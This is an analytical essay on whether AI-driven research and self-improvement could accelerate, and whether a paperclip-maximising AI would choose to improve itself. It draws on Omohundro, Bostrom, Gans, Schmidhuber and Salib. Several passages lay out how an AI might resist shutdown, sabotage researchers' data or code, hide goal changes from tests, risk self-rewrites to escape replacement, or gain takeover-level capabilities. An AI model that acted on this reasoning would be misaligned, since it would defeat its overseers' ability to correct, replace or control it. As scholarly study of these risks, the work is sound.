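*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same threshold of one with a different model. It defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects. Suppose an improvement in AI could raise research productivity by 12%, but only half of that gain, 6%, survives review, testing and installation in the next model. If the same improvement makes the next one 5% harder to find, the reproduction number is 6/5, and gains build on one another. If only a third of the gain survives, the number is 4/5, and gains die away. A backlog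 of code waiting for review, such as Anthropic's, can therefore determine whether gains build or die away.

In Burtsev's model, more chips or staff can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so the speed of progress alone doesn't prove whether a loop has crossed the threshold of one. Just above that threshold, the acceleration may be too slight to notice. The length of a development cycle also limits how fast a gain can grow, because it can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and two cycles a year, a gain can grow by at most 44% a year.

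Measuring one company may also miss part of the loop. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so their joint progress builds on itself, although neither company's would alone.

Tom Davidson, who has spent several years modelling AI-driven growth, thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He thinks it is only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. He divides the loop into three stages.

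- Better models do more research work. Davidson's estimate of this stage has risen a lot, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in the amount of work done.
- More research work raises total research effort. Progress doubled without running short of computing power, he argues, which rules out the strictest views of that bottleneck but leaves open one that appears later.
- More research effort produces better models. He has raised this estimate slightly, because some of the speed-up came from methods such as reinforcement learning that made progress easier.

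The second stage is the weakest part of the argument. Davidson assumes that computing power did not accelerate, but METR is confident about this only for the computing power used in training. If Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, as Tadepalli argues, the doubling is weak evidence of what extra labour can achieve alone. Davidson thinks the outcome "could go either way". He adds that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without a self-sustaining acceleration, and that society is not ready for that.

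Cotra's estimate that AI has made researchers about ten times as productive can go into the same calculation. She assumes that labour and computing power matter equally, so a tenfold rise in labour raises total research effort by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. That is about 7% per point if spread evenly over 16 ECI points, or about 15% per point, at the threshold, if nearly all of it came with the last eight. Scores and productivity figures for each successive model would distinguish the two cases, but Anthropic has not published them in that form.

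Because METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, it is evidence about narrow acceleration and says little about the broad kind.

### Do harder ideas rule out an explosion?

Philosophers were debating diminishing returns well before anyone could measure AI's effect on AI research. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) examines the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this claim depends on growth assumptions that its defenders, including Chalmers and Bostrom, have not supported well enough.

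According to *Summary*, an outline of Thorstad's paper for readers on an effective altruism forum, one of his objections is that very fast growth over a long period is an extraordinary claim that needs many excellent reasons. Until someone provides them, people should give it a very low probability. Another objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Even a small decline in research productivity matters if it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. For example, if productivity fell by 5% a round, it would be down to 36% of its original level after 20 rounds and 8% after 50.

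The best-known evidence that research becomes less productive over time comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020). The paper compared research effort with results in several industries and found that effort had risen steeply while productivity fell. By the time of the study, maintaining the regular doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had also fallen in agriculture and medicine.

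These findings are strong, but they do not show that an AI research loop would die out. Bloom and colleagues studied industries in which discoveries did not produce researchers. Denser chips helped engineers design the next generation, but the number of engineers grew because companies hired more of them. Once AI does the research, better algorithms let a company run more and better AI researchers on the same chips.

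The standard equation for research makes the difference clear:

*Ȧ* = *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *R* is research effort, *λ* is how much extra effort helps, and *β* is how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5. With a fixed number of human researchers, the total elasticity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and progress slows down, as Thorstad expects. With full automation and no other bottleneck, *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The total is then 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and progress accelerates even though ideas become harder to find at the same rate as before. In this second case, progress accelerates whenever *λ* divided by *β*, the return to research, is greater than one.

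Chips had a very high return by this measure, even though ideas were getting harder to find throughout. Chip density doubled about 20 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort came with roughly five doublings of density. A fair objection is that twice the chip density is not twice the intelligence, but this concerns how to measure output rather than how hard ideas are to find.

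Bostrom expressed the same balance in *Superintelligence* with a formula that sets the rate at which intelligence grows equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to being improved. If both double, the rate stays the same. The formula is hard to dispute, but it can't be used to predict anything without values for both quantities. Thorstad objects that Bostrom did not establish that recalcitrance would be low.

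Chalmers relied on a similar assumption, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He pointed out that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems small, yet Turing's work led to the computer. This is suggestive, but it is a single case from a time when the field was new and full of easy discoveries. It cannot show that the same advantage would achieve as much after decades of progress, which is the point at issue.

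Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the dispute as one about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much ability a mind gains when it applies its existing ability to improving itself. He argues that past research is a poor guide to these returns, because the researchers' brains stayed the same while their discoveries accumulated. He also calls for formal models that can be compared with data, and the 2026 papers are a step toward such models.

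### Estimates of the return to research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson reviewed the available data and concluded that, once AI had automated AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Both later helped write a broader review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Their 20 co-authors included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. The review reports estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI.

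If the return stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half, partly because an AI workforce can grow quickly. Chan and colleagues calculate that the current pace of efficiency improvements would multiply that workforce 100-fold in months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

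They acknowledge that the estimates use limited data and simple models, and that the conclusion holds only if the return stays above one as the easy ideas run out. They also note that training runs can take three months or more, and that the evidence is mixed on whether computing power would hold research back. They judge that AI had not yet raised productivity enough to trigger an explosion but that newer systems were probably getting close, which agrees with Cunningham and colleagues.

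The history of AI gives some support to the sceptics. Evans (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, finds that each breakthrough, from the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet to large language models, made room for more new ideas, which then ran out faster than before. Burtsev's model allows for the same outcome, since a reproduction number above one can fall below it as a method nears its limits, and another breakthrough can raise it again. Progress might then come in spurts, and its overall speed would depend on how soon AI could make the breakthroughs too.

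Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, explains that progress can speed up while each improvement takes more work, as long as the amount of work grows faster still. Faster progress would therefore not by itself refute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Developers and AI agents recorded 7.38 billion code changes on the software platform GitHub in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Sunehag sets a stricter test for recursive self-improvement than faster progress, in which each system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work.

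### What measurements could settle

Much of the old debate now turns on quantities that AI companies could measure.

| Point of disagreement | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Whether growing research effort outweighs diminishing returns | Computing power used to train models since 2024, and yearly spending on staff, experiments and AI research work |
| How much a better model speeds up research | A trial that gives some researchers a newer model at random |
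| Whether extra labour helps without extra computing power | Projects that receive random amounts of each |
| Whether larger models need larger experiments | Records of how well results from small models held up in large ones |
| Whether narrow gains spread to other abilities | Progress over time on tasks that are hard to grade |

*Disputed quantities and how to measure them*

For some of these, even basic figures are missing. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research. Randomly dividing staff and chips between projects would be expensive, so they suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be opinions, and people have misjudged AI's help before, but the managers regularly choose between researchers and computing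 power.

Good data would not settle other parts of the disagreement. Thorstad's burden of proof concerns how sceptical to be before seeing the evidence, which no trial at Anthropic can determine. The elasticities may also change once AI passes human ability at research, and nobody has measured them beyond that point. A company could measure its loop's strength at 0.8 one year and 1.1 the next, and still not know whether it would stay above one long enough to produce a superintelligence.

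## Whether a paperclip AI would choose to improve itself

An AI that was able to improve itself would still need a reason to do it. Most versions of the paperclip scenario take the reason for granted, because a more intelligent AI could make more paperclips. But the improved AI might turn out to have a different goal, and then it would make fewer paperclips or none. Whether a paperclip AI would take that chance depends on its motives, however fast it could improve. ("Want" and "motive" describe what would serve an AI's goal here, and don't imply feelings.)

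### The chess machine

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that almost any goal, even playing good chess, gives an AI a reason to improve itself. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a talk on the paper, Omohundro predicted that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources.

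Nobody would have to program these behaviours. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) states each one as a conditional. If a machine's goal is to play good chess and better algorithms would help, it should try to improve its algorithms. If more resources would help, it should try to get them. If changing its goal would mean less chess, it should resist the change.

Omohundro treats getting resources and using them well as separate drives. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot would try to make its search more efficient, and it would also look for resources that others hold, which it might get by trade, manipulation or theft. In the 2008 paper, he says that locking up the machine's code would not remove its reason to improve, because the lock would be another problem to solve in order to play better chess.

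A machine has a reason to improve itself if doing so would help it achieve its goal, but other reasons can outweigh this one. Suppose a game-playing machine wins half its games, and could raise that to 60% by spending the time of ten games rewriting its search algorithm. If it has time for 100 games, it would win 54 with the rewrite and 50 without it. If it has time for only 40, it would win 18 with the rewrite and 20 without it. The rewrite is worthwhile only if the machine has time for more than 60 games. A goal with no end date, such as making as many paperclips as possible, nearly always leaves enough time.

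The argument also assumes that the machine can represent its own program as something it could change, which AlphaZero cannot do. It therefore applies to an AI that already has fairly general capability, and doesn't explain how a narrow program would acquire that capability.

### Bostrom's exceptions

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued more carefully that some intermediate goals are useful for many different final goals, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The five he lists are staying in existence, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

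Bostrom allowed that an AI might not always choose to become more intelligent. Doing so may take more time or computing power than it is worth, and an AI with access to reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own. Its goal could include not knowing certain facts. It might also have strategic reasons to stay as it is, for example if its owner would trust it less after a rewrite. Bostrom thought the reason to improve would be strongest for an AI with an unlimited goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, which describes the paperclip AI.

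More recent writing makes the claim with fewer qualifications. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says, "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will." It adds that people may not like the changes an AI would want to make to itself.

Two items on Bostrom's list, becoming more intelligent and keeping the same final goal, can conflict. Critics of Omohundro's conclusion start from this conflict.

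### Gans's model

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) analyses the paperclip AI with an economic model called a jungle, which replaces the trading in ordinary economic models with taking by force. Every agent has a level of strength, and a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. Using strength uses up no resources, and weak agents can't band together. Gans derives three propositions from this model.

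1. If the AI is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources, it ends up with everything.
2. If the AI starts with no strength but can buy it, and each increase brings in more resources than it costs, the AI keeps buying until it is stronger than everyone.
3. If an AI can improve only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and gaining power takes a specialist in power, then a paperclip AI will never switch on that specialist.

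The first two propositions reproduce the catastrophe. Suppose ten people, ranked by strength, own 10 tonnes of wire each. The AI also has 10 tonnes and can make a million paperclips from each tonne. Becoming stronger than the weakest person uses no wire, overtaking the next uses 1 tonne, the next 2, and so on up to 9 tonnes for the strongest. The AI overtakes all ten people because each step gains it 10 tonnes, more than the step uses. It takes 100 tonnes from them and uses 45 to improve itself. With its original 10 tonnes, it has 65 left, enough for 65 million paperclips.

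Even in this model, the catastrophe doesn't always happen. If the steps used up 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 tonnes, the fifth would use up more than it brought in, so the AI would stop after four and six people would keep their wire.

The AI can also invest in technology that would let it make paperclips from more kinds of material. Paperclips currently need certain metals, so most of the planet is useless to a paperclip maker. Gans assumes that each further investment brings a smaller return, so the AI stops investing when another tonne of material used for research would make only one more tonne usable.

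The outcome is different in the third proposition because the AI improves in a different way. Gans divides the specialists the AI could switch on into research AIs, which find better ways to turn materials into clips, and power-seeking AIs, which find ways to take things from others.

| What the paperclip AI does | Wire it ends up with | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Switches on nothing | 10 tonnes | 10 million |
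| Switches on a research AI, which uses up 2 tonnes and makes 5 tonnes of its scrap usable | 13 tonnes | 13 million |
| Switches on a power-seeking AI | None | None |
| Gains power itself, which Gans's assumptions rule out | 65 tonnes | 65 million |

*The paperclip AI's choices in the example*

The paperclip AI won't switch on a power-seeking AI, which would take everything it has. The power-seeking AI's only goal is power, so it takes resources from weaker agents, including the paperclip AI, and spends them all on becoming stronger, leaving no wire for paperclips. A rule that it must hand over anything it doesn't need would not help, because it would always need more. A research AI is safe to switch on because it has no power, so the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it.

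Gans argues that an AI deciding whether to improve itself faces the same control problem that people have with AI, because it would be switching on a stronger agent that has different interests and wants more than the paperclip AI can spare. If people can't control such an agent, a paperclip AI can't either, and it would be intelligent enough to see this and leave the agent off. Gans concludes that it would then get materials only through voluntary trade, so its existence could not make people worse off. The claim that people could not be worse off is too strong even for an ordinary market, where a very large buyer of steel can raise the price for everyone else.

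### Do the assumptions hold?

Gans's first assumption, that an AI improves only by switching on specialists, comes from the economics of specialisation. Charles Babbage argued in the nineteenth century that mental work, like factory work, benefits from being divided up. This is a good reason to expect an AI to use specialists for some tasks, but it does not show that the AI has no other way to improve. AlphaGo Zero became much stronger by adjusting its own network, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents edited their own code, both without having to hand control to a separate agent with a different goal.

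The second assumption requires a clear line between doing research and seeking power. Gans's example of research is an AI that turns wood into metal for paperclips, and his example of seeking power is an AI that attacks buildings and pulls them down for their metal. Many useful discoveries could serve both purposes. A machine that dismantles abandoned buildings can also dismantle occupied ones, and an AI that finds flaws in the factory's software has learned how to break into other people's software. A paperclip AI that switched on only research AIs could still become powerful by using what they found.

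A specialist in gaining power also doesn't need to have power as its final goal. A company can hire a security guard who is stronger than its managers, and the guard usually doesn't take over. The paperclip AI could give its specialist the goal of supplying it with wire. Gans replies that such a specialist could never be certain its work was finished, so it would keep gathering power in case it needed more, just as Bostrom's AI keeps making clips after the first million.

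That reply shows that the two AIs would have some conflict of interest, but the third proposition holds only if the conflict is severe enough to leave the paperclip AI worse off. If the specialist in the example kept two-thirds of the 65 tonnes and handed over the rest, the paperclip AI would have almost 22 tonnes, more than any research AI could give it.

The result also depends on how likely the specialist is to hand over everything. If that probability is *q*, and the specialist would otherwise hand over nothing, the paperclip AI could expect 65*q* million clips, which exceeds the 13 million from research when *q* is above 20%. Gans in effect sets *q* to zero. An AI that cared only about the expected number of clips might accept a plan even if it would probably end up with none.

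Another difficulty is that stronger agents in the jungle take whatever weaker ones have. A paperclip AI with no power would lose its 10 tonnes to anyone who wanted them, and would then have nothing to lose by switching on a power-seeking AI. Gans's conclusion therefore depends on something protecting the AI's property. He suggests that AIs might support property rights because those rights protect them, which is plausible, but the jungle has no property rights.

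Gans accepts that his result depends on how an AI improves. If an AI can rewrite itself and commit the new version to its original goal, it does not have to trust anyone else, and the second proposition applies again. He leaves open whether such a commitment is possible and says researchers should focus on that question.

### A program that proves its rewrites

One design for self-improvement keeps the goal in place by construction. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite serves its goal. The machine starts with two parts. One deals with the world, perhaps badly, and could be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, what it knows about its surroundings, and its goal, which is usually to maximise

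*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t*, *T* is the end of the machine's life, and E means the expected value of the sum. For a paperclip machine, *r* could be the number of clips made each second.

The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the program, each with an attempted proof that making the rewrite now leads to a higher *u* than leaving the program as it is. When a proof succeeds, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace even the proof searcher. The current goal is the standard for every change, so the machine would adopt a new goal only if it could prove that doing so would produce more paperclips.

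If the machine left its program as it is, the program would go on searching, so a rewrite has to be better than what further search would bring. Suppose a rewrite would bring the machine 105 paperclips. If it would otherwise find a rewrite tomorrow that brings 110, but would lose 2 paperclips to the delay, waiting would bring 108. The machine could not prove that 105 is better, so it would wait. This is why Schmidhuber calls the machine's rewrites globally optimal, relative to its axioms and computing power.

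The machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of these may be about useful rewrites. A real machine would run out of time and memory long before it reached that limit. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because if a rewrite can't be proved useful, "humans cannot do much either." But tests can support an improvement that nobody has proved, as they did in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

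Requiring proof also favours improvements to narrow, well-defined parts of the machine's work, where its reasoning would be easiest to trust but the possible gains are limited. The machine might prove that a new sorting routine gives the same answers in half the time. To prove that buying a steelworks would lead to more paperclips, it would need true axioms about the steel market, the workers and the people who might object.

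### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff identified a more basic problem. They compared a line of self-modifying agents to a row of identical tiles, in which each agent builds another with the same goal and the same standards of proof. The problem is that an agent must trust its successor's reasoning before the successor has done any.

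*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the problem for a simple agent that chooses each action in three steps.

1. A fallback rule gives a default action, which could be to do nothing.
2. A suggester, which is clever but not fully trusted, may propose another action, with a proof that it is at least as good as the default.
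3. A checker goes through the proof. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default action if it isn't.

As long as everything the agent can prove is true, it should never do worse than its default. Now suppose that the proposed action is to replace the agent with a successor of the same design and a better suggester. The agent has to prove that this is safe. It can't examine the successor's future choices one by one, because the successor will find proofs that the present suggester has not. It needs a general principle, that whatever the successor proves is true:

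□*φ* → *φ*

Here *φ* is any statement, □*φ* means that the successor can prove *φ*, and the arrow means "if … then".

If both agents use the same axioms, the principle has a consequence that those axioms can't prove. When *φ* is the statement 0 = 1, the principle becomes "if the axioms prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not equal to 1, this means that the axioms never prove a contradiction. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

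A theorem by the logician Martin Löb extends the problem to other statements. Löb showed that a system can prove "if I can prove *φ*, then *φ* is true" only when it can already prove *φ*. The agent can therefore trust the successor's proof of a statement only if the agent could have proved that statement itself. A better suggester would be valuable for what it finds later, but the agent cannot approve it in advance on that basis.

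The agent can't add the principle as an axiom and use the enlarged set of axioms for both itself and its successor, because that set would be inconsistent. An inconsistent set of axioms proves every statement, so the checker would accept proofs that any action, even the worst, was at least as good as the default.

Fallenstein and Soares give an example that needs no formal logic. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have a sound argument that someone will press it after that. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it is fine to wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox.

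An agent that can't assume its later self reasons correctly avoids this mistake, because it can't prove that waiting is safe and so presses the button. But the same lack of trust keeps it from making useful rewrites. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle has to let the agent trust its successor without bringing the paradox back.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same difficulty. Fallenstein and Soares point out that their agent is essentially a Gödel machine if by default it keeps choosing actions in the same way, and that it is then very hard for the suggester to prove that any change is an improvement.

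### Partial ways round it

One solution is to give each successor slightly weaker axioms. Level 0 consists of the standard axioms of mathematics. Level 1 adds the principle that everything provable at level 0 is true, level 2 adds the same principle for level 1, and so on. An agent at level 7 can trust a successor at level 6, which can trust one at level 5. After seven rewrites, the agent reaches level 0 and can't justify another in this way. Starting at level 1,000 would allow a thousand rewrites, but the number would still be fixed at the beginning.

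Another solution lets the levels rise with each rewrite. Logicians can construct an endless sequence of sound systems in which each trusts the next, but only about statements that something holds at every step, where a computer can check any single step. If a computer could in principle simulate the world, "The AI does not destroy the world up to time *n*", for every *n*, is such a statement. The agent can then justify any number of rewrites.

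Fallenstein and Soares outline how to use this for an agent that maximises reward. The agent has to give less weight to later rewards, so that their total weight is finite. When the agent compares two plans, rewards after a distant date then can't affect the result by more than a known amount, which shrinks as the date moves further away. The agent can therefore make the comparison through a series of finite calculations, which have the required form. The solution would not directly cover an AI with Arbital's version of the paperclip goal, which gives later clips the same weight as earlier ones.

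A third approach replaces proofs with probabilities. The computer scientist Paul Christiano and colleagues tried to avoid the obstacle this way, but their system had the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. More recent work requires only that an agent see no advantage in changing how it makes decisions. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, which builds on a theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, examines an agent that doesn't know exactly what its later self will judge to be best. If its error is at most *ε*, no self-modification can look more than *ε* better to it. The error would have to shrink towards zero as the agent learned, which the result doesn't guarantee.

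These results limit what an AI can know about its successor, but an AI can rewrite itself without that knowledge. The Löbian obstacle would stop only an AI that required proof, and nobody builds leading AI systems that way. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is an unrealistic way to reason about the physical world, though they expect similar problems in other frameworks. For an AI that relies on tests and past experience, the question Gans left open becomes how likely the goal is to survive and how much risk the AI will accept.

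### Would an AI fear its own successor?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Salib argues that an AI would usually find it too risky to improve itself. The paper applies the standard case for AI risk to an AI that is considering an upgrade. That case holds that more capable systems can have any goal, tend to seek resources whatever their goal is, and are difficult to align, meaning that it is hard to give them the intended goal. If those claims give people a reason to fear a more capable AI, they give a less capable AI the same reason.

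Salib praises Gans's paper but thinks its assumptions are too strong, and tries to reach its conclusion without them. His argument covers an AI that builds a successor and one that retrains itself. In both cases, the AI must judge beforehand whether the resulting system will share its goal.

Salib gives two reasons why being able to copy its goal exactly may not give an AI an advantage over people here. The first is that the goal may refer to the AI itself, since it is easier to train a system by rewarding it for the paperclips it makes than for every paperclip made anywhere in the world. If such an AI gives a successor the same kind of goal, the successor will want to make as many paperclips as possible itself, and will be a stronger competitor for steel.

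The other reason is that training may not produce the goal that the designers rewarded. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world, where each chest needed a key. Keys were always scarcer than chests during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The AI learned to pursue keys as well as chests, so when the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

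Something similar could happen to a paperclip AI. Suppose its designers rewarded it for making clips, but it learned to value bending metal into the shape of a clip. It retrains itself using the original reward, and the new version discovers that casting clips in moulds is faster. The new version is better by the designers' standard but a disaster by the old version's, because it will use all the metal for casting, leaving none to bend. The old version could not easily pass on this goal, because it would be spread across billions of numbers in its network that nobody knows how to interpret.

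Whether a paperclip AI would choose to improve itself depends on when it becomes able to do so, to recognise the risk that an improved version might not share its goal, and to align that version with its goal.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What Salib expects the AI to do |
|---|---|
| Improving, recognising the risk, aligning | Improve at first, then pause until it can align the next version |
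| Improving, aligning, recognising the risk | Improve without pausing |
| Recognising the risk, improving, aligning | Wait until it can align the next version |
| Recognising the risk, aligning, improving | Wait until it can improve |
| Aligning first, then the other two in either order | Improve as soon as it can |

*How the order of abilities affects self-improvement*

Salib thinks an AI will most probably become able to recognise the risk of self-improvement first, to improve AI systems second, and to align the improved systems last. Recognising the risk requires only understanding that one has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. Improving an AI requires that understanding and advanced technical skill. Aligning the improved AI is harder still, because most ways of making a capable AI do not give it the intended goal. Humans fit this pattern, since almost anyone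 can follow the plot of a *Terminator* film, few people can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment.

He therefore predicted that progress would level off around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Events since then support the order in which he expected abilities to emerge, but progress has not levelled off as he predicted. In 2024 he judged that GPT-4 could explain the risk but did not yet seem very good at machine-learning research. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was choosing experiments more efficiently than human experts and progress at Anthropic had sped up, although alignment was still unsolved.

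This doesn't refute the argument, because people were running the research, and Salib had warned that they might push AI past human level themselves. But it limits what an AI's reluctance could achieve. To slow its own improvement, an AI would have to refuse the work or sabotage it. Salib considers sabotage, in which AIs corrupt researchers' data or add bugs to their code. He thinks AIs might cooperate more easily than rival companies do, because they could show one another their own code and there would be few of them at first. An AI that could sabotage research unnoticed would already be dangerous, even if it never improved itself.

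### Improvements that leave the goal alone

Salib's argument is strongest for retraining and for building a new kind of AI. An AI could also run the same program on faster chips, or run many copies of it. Neither method changes the numbers that encode the AI's goal, so the AI doesn't have to understand those numbers to preserve them.

Salib argues that copying itself or moving to faster chips would also carry risks for the AI. A large group can behave in ways that none of its members intend, as companies and governments do, and copies with self-centred goals would compete. Faster chips might require the AI to build a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice. A mind running thousands of times faster would also experience every physical action as extremely slow, which might change its priorities.

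These are reasons for caution, but they don't restore the original argument. An AI can rent more computers without building a factory. Salib also accepts that two AIs have the same interests if each wants as many paperclips in the universe as possible, as the AI does in most versions of the scenario. Copies of that AI would have no reason to fight over who made them. He may well be right that training usually produces self-centred goals, but that depends on how people train AIs, and a particular AI could be an exception.

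An AI could also limit the danger from copies by giving each a short task and deleting it afterwards. It could test an improved version in isolation before giving it any control. A test might miss a change of goal, especially if the new version was clever enough to hide it. But the AI could begin with the safest improvements and use the extra ability to study alignment. It might become much more capable than humans before it had to consider a risky change.

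### How much risk is worth taking

Rewriting its own code can be worthwhile for the AI even if the rewrite might change its goal. Suppose the rewrite would multiply the AI's paperclip output by *g* if the goal survived, and would lead to no paperclips otherwise. If the goal survives with probability *p*, the rewrite increases the expected number of paperclips whenever *p* × *g* is greater than 1. For a tenfold gain, the goal would need more than a 10% chance of surviving.

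An AI that expects people to replace it has even less to lose by rewriting itself. Salib mentions that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, and treats this as a reason for an AI to obstruct new models, but it is also a reason for the AI to risk a rewrite. If the AI has a 90% chance of being shut down, it can expect to produce on average only a tenth of its normal output by staying as it is. A rewrite that avoided the shutdown and doubled its output would then be worthwhile if it had more than a 5% chance of preserving the goal.

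An AI with a limited goal has more reason to be cautious about improving itself. If it has to make a million paperclips and is already 99% likely to succeed, becoming more intelligent can raise its chance of success by at most one percentage point. It should refuse any rewrite that has more than a 1% chance of destroying its goal before the clips are finished. Omohundro's reason for self-improvement still applies to this AI, but Salib's reason against it can easily be stronger.

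An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible could have reason to keep rewriting itself even if it would probably lose that goal along the way. Suppose each rewrite raises its output by 10% and has a 5% chance of losing the goal. Each rewrite then multiplies expected output by 1.10 × 0.95, or 1.045, so the AI has a reason to make another. After 50 rewrites, expected output is about nine times the starting level, but the chance that the AI still wants paperclips is only 8%. The most likely result would be a far more capable AI that wanted something else. This is an exception to the premise that the AI's goal survives rewriting, because the AI would be risking the goal to make more paperclips.

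## The paperclip scenario with self-improvement taken out

A paperclip AI that refused to rewrite itself could still be dangerous. Salib, who argues that AIs will avoid improving themselves, accepts that disaster doesn't require self-improvement, because people might build a dangerous superintelligence without help from AI. We can see how much the paperclip scenario depends on self-improvement by changing the story one step at a time and checking which of its seven premises still hold.

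*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) separates five ideas that people often combine under the name "take-off", and its argument that AI might take power from people assumes none of them. Progress towards very powerful AI might be fast, break with past trends, or leave one actor far ahead of everyone else. AI might speed up AI research so much that growth becomes explosive, or a single system might repeatedly improve itself. A company that bought ten times as many chips could make fast progress without any self-improvement, and rivals that bought as many could keep up with it.

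The outcome can vary too. Bostrom's story ends in extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, analyse what would have to fail for AI to cause one of three permanent losses: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, or permanent disempowerment. In permanent disempowerment, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose all real influence over the future and any way of regaining it. They conclude that recursive improvement is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe, though it could make one more likely by outpacing safeguards.

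### An AI that improves only at making clips

Suppose the factory controller keeps improving, but only at making paperclips. Its goal still has no safe stopping point (premise 2) and does nothing to protect people (premise 7). But the controller has no general capability (premise 1), getting better at making paperclips does not make it better at planning, persuasion or technology (premise 4), and it has no lead over anyone who might switch it off (premise 5). So the catastrophe does not follow, however good the controller becomes at its task.

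More access would let it do more damage. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a narrow capability can have large effects through a powerful interface. Suppose the owner connects the controller to a bank account holding $50 million, and it spends all of it on steel at $1,000 a tonne. It gets 50,000 tonnes, about 1/40,000 of the world's yearly output. The owner may be ruined, but deliveries stop when the money runs out. The controller can't borrow more, deceive a supplier or work out why the steel has stopped coming.

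The LessWrong entry's version without an intelligence explosion requires a borderline AGI and a society that AI already largely runs, as well as a narrow trick. Getting better at bending wire produces neither the AGI nor the society, so that version doesn't rescue this story.

### When the one skill is dangerous

Some narrow skills are much more dangerous than making paperclips. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, starts from the usual argument that an AI could become superintelligent and then take over the world. Superintelligence matters in this argument only because it includes the abilities needed for a takeover. An AI with just those abilities would be as dangerous, even if it were mediocre at everything else.

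Sotala calls these abilities crucial capabilities and concentrates on cyberwarfare, biological warfare and social manipulation. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter he was summarising, he adds that they could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. The skill an AI would need depends on the defences it faced. A virus designer would have to be far more skilled in a world that could produce a vaccine within days than in one that needed a year. Some disasters need no unusual skill, since a person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

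Sotala distinguishes Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which is enough to take over the world, from a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. Skill at cyberattacks or in biology could plausibly give an AI a major advantage without a decisive one.

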